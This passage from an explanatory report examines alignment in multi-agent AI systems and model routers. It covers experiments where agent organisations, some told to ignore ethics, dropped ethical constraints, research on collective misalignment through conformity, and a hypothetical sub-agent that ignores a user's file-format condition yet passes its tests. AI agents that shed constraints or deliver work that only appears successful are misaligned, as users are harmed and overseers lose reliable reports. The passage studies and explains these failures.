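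Changing the organisation mattered less than changing the model. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, varying the number of agents from 3 to 16, their roles and their lines of communication. These features had little effect on the scores. The proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a clearer effect.

The grading seems sound enough to support the main comparison. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing where they came from, and gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The language-model grader had given 0.42 and 0.85. Human and machine scores correlated moderately, at 0.57, and the raters were members of the public, not ethics specialists.

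Shen and colleagues designed the tasks so that business and ethical goals would conflict, so the results do not show how often organisations lose constraints in ordinary work. The scores are also weak evidence of whether an organisation's goals stay coherent over time. A better test would give the same organisation a series of related decisions and check whether it made the same trade-off each time.

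Other research suggests that the number of models matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026) found that interaction between models can magnify their biases, create new ones or reverse their individual preferences. These effects do not grow in proportion to group size, so a test with five agents may not reliably predict how fifty will behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) points to conformity as a cause of such failures.

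The resemblance between multi-agent systems and human organisations may be useful, but is easy to overstate. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* reports that failures catalogued from 1,642 records of multi-agent systems fit almost perfectly into a list of problems that every organisation has to solve. A list that general might fit almost any failure, so the match does not show that remedies from human organisations would work in multi-agent systems.

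### Products that choose between models

A router chooses between models before any of them has written an answer. OpenAI used this design when it released GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The GPT-5 system card described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the request needed tools, and explicit instructions such as a request to think hard.

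OpenAI said it trained the router on signals including when users manually switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. The router therefore resembles the learned arbiter in Arbi-Q, which has its own reward. If users prefer a quick, agreeable answer to a slow, accurate one, the preference and correctness signals could conflict. The router's choice would then depend on how OpenAI weights those signals, even if neither model changes.

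The system also switched users to smaller versions of the models once they reached a usage limit. After a day of heavy use, a question might therefore go to a weaker model in the evening than it would have in the morning.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the launch that the router had been out of action for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. It also restored GPT-4o, an older model, for paying users who had objected to losing it. In September 2025, it said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. This makes the router part of the product's safety measures, because if it misses a sign of distress, a less careful model could handle the conversation.

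Other products run several agents on parts of one job. *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the built-in support for delegating work to sub-agents in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. The post applies the findings of Shen and colleagues to the tool and recommends settings to guard against the same failures. The concern is reasonable, although the consultancy and software experiments did not test Codex CLI.

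For example, a user might ask for a faster program without changing the format of its saved files. The main agent could divide the job among four sub-agents and mention this condition to only three of them. The fourth might then choose a faster file format and pass all its tests, so its work would look successful until the user tried to open an old file.

### What users can observe

Someone using such a product may notice that its answers become weaker, colder or more cautious partway through a conversation. A switch to another model could cause this, but so could randomness in how a model picks tokens, a new topic, or the loss of an early instruction in a long conversation. The developer may also have updated a model or its hidden instructions since the previous message.

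Even many reports taken together may not identify the cause. Suppose one model refuses 10% of a certain kind of request and another refuses 40%. If a router sends 30% of such requests to the second model, users see a refusal rate of

0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.19

A single model could also refuse 19% of the time, so the rate does not show whether a router is involved. Nor do refusals that cluster around certain topics, because a router or a single model may respond to the topic. People who complain publicly are also unlikely to be representative of users. Altman's account of the launch is stronger evidence than such complaints because OpenAI could see that the router had stopped working.

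An operator could isolate the router's effect by saving conversations and generating the next reply many times under different arrangements. The operator could let the router choose the model as usual, use one model throughout, or pick a model at random while keeping each model's share of requests the same. If replies were more cautious with the router than with random selection, the router's choices would be responsible. If both arrangements gave the same mixture of replies, the variation would come from differences between the two models, and a better router might not remove it.
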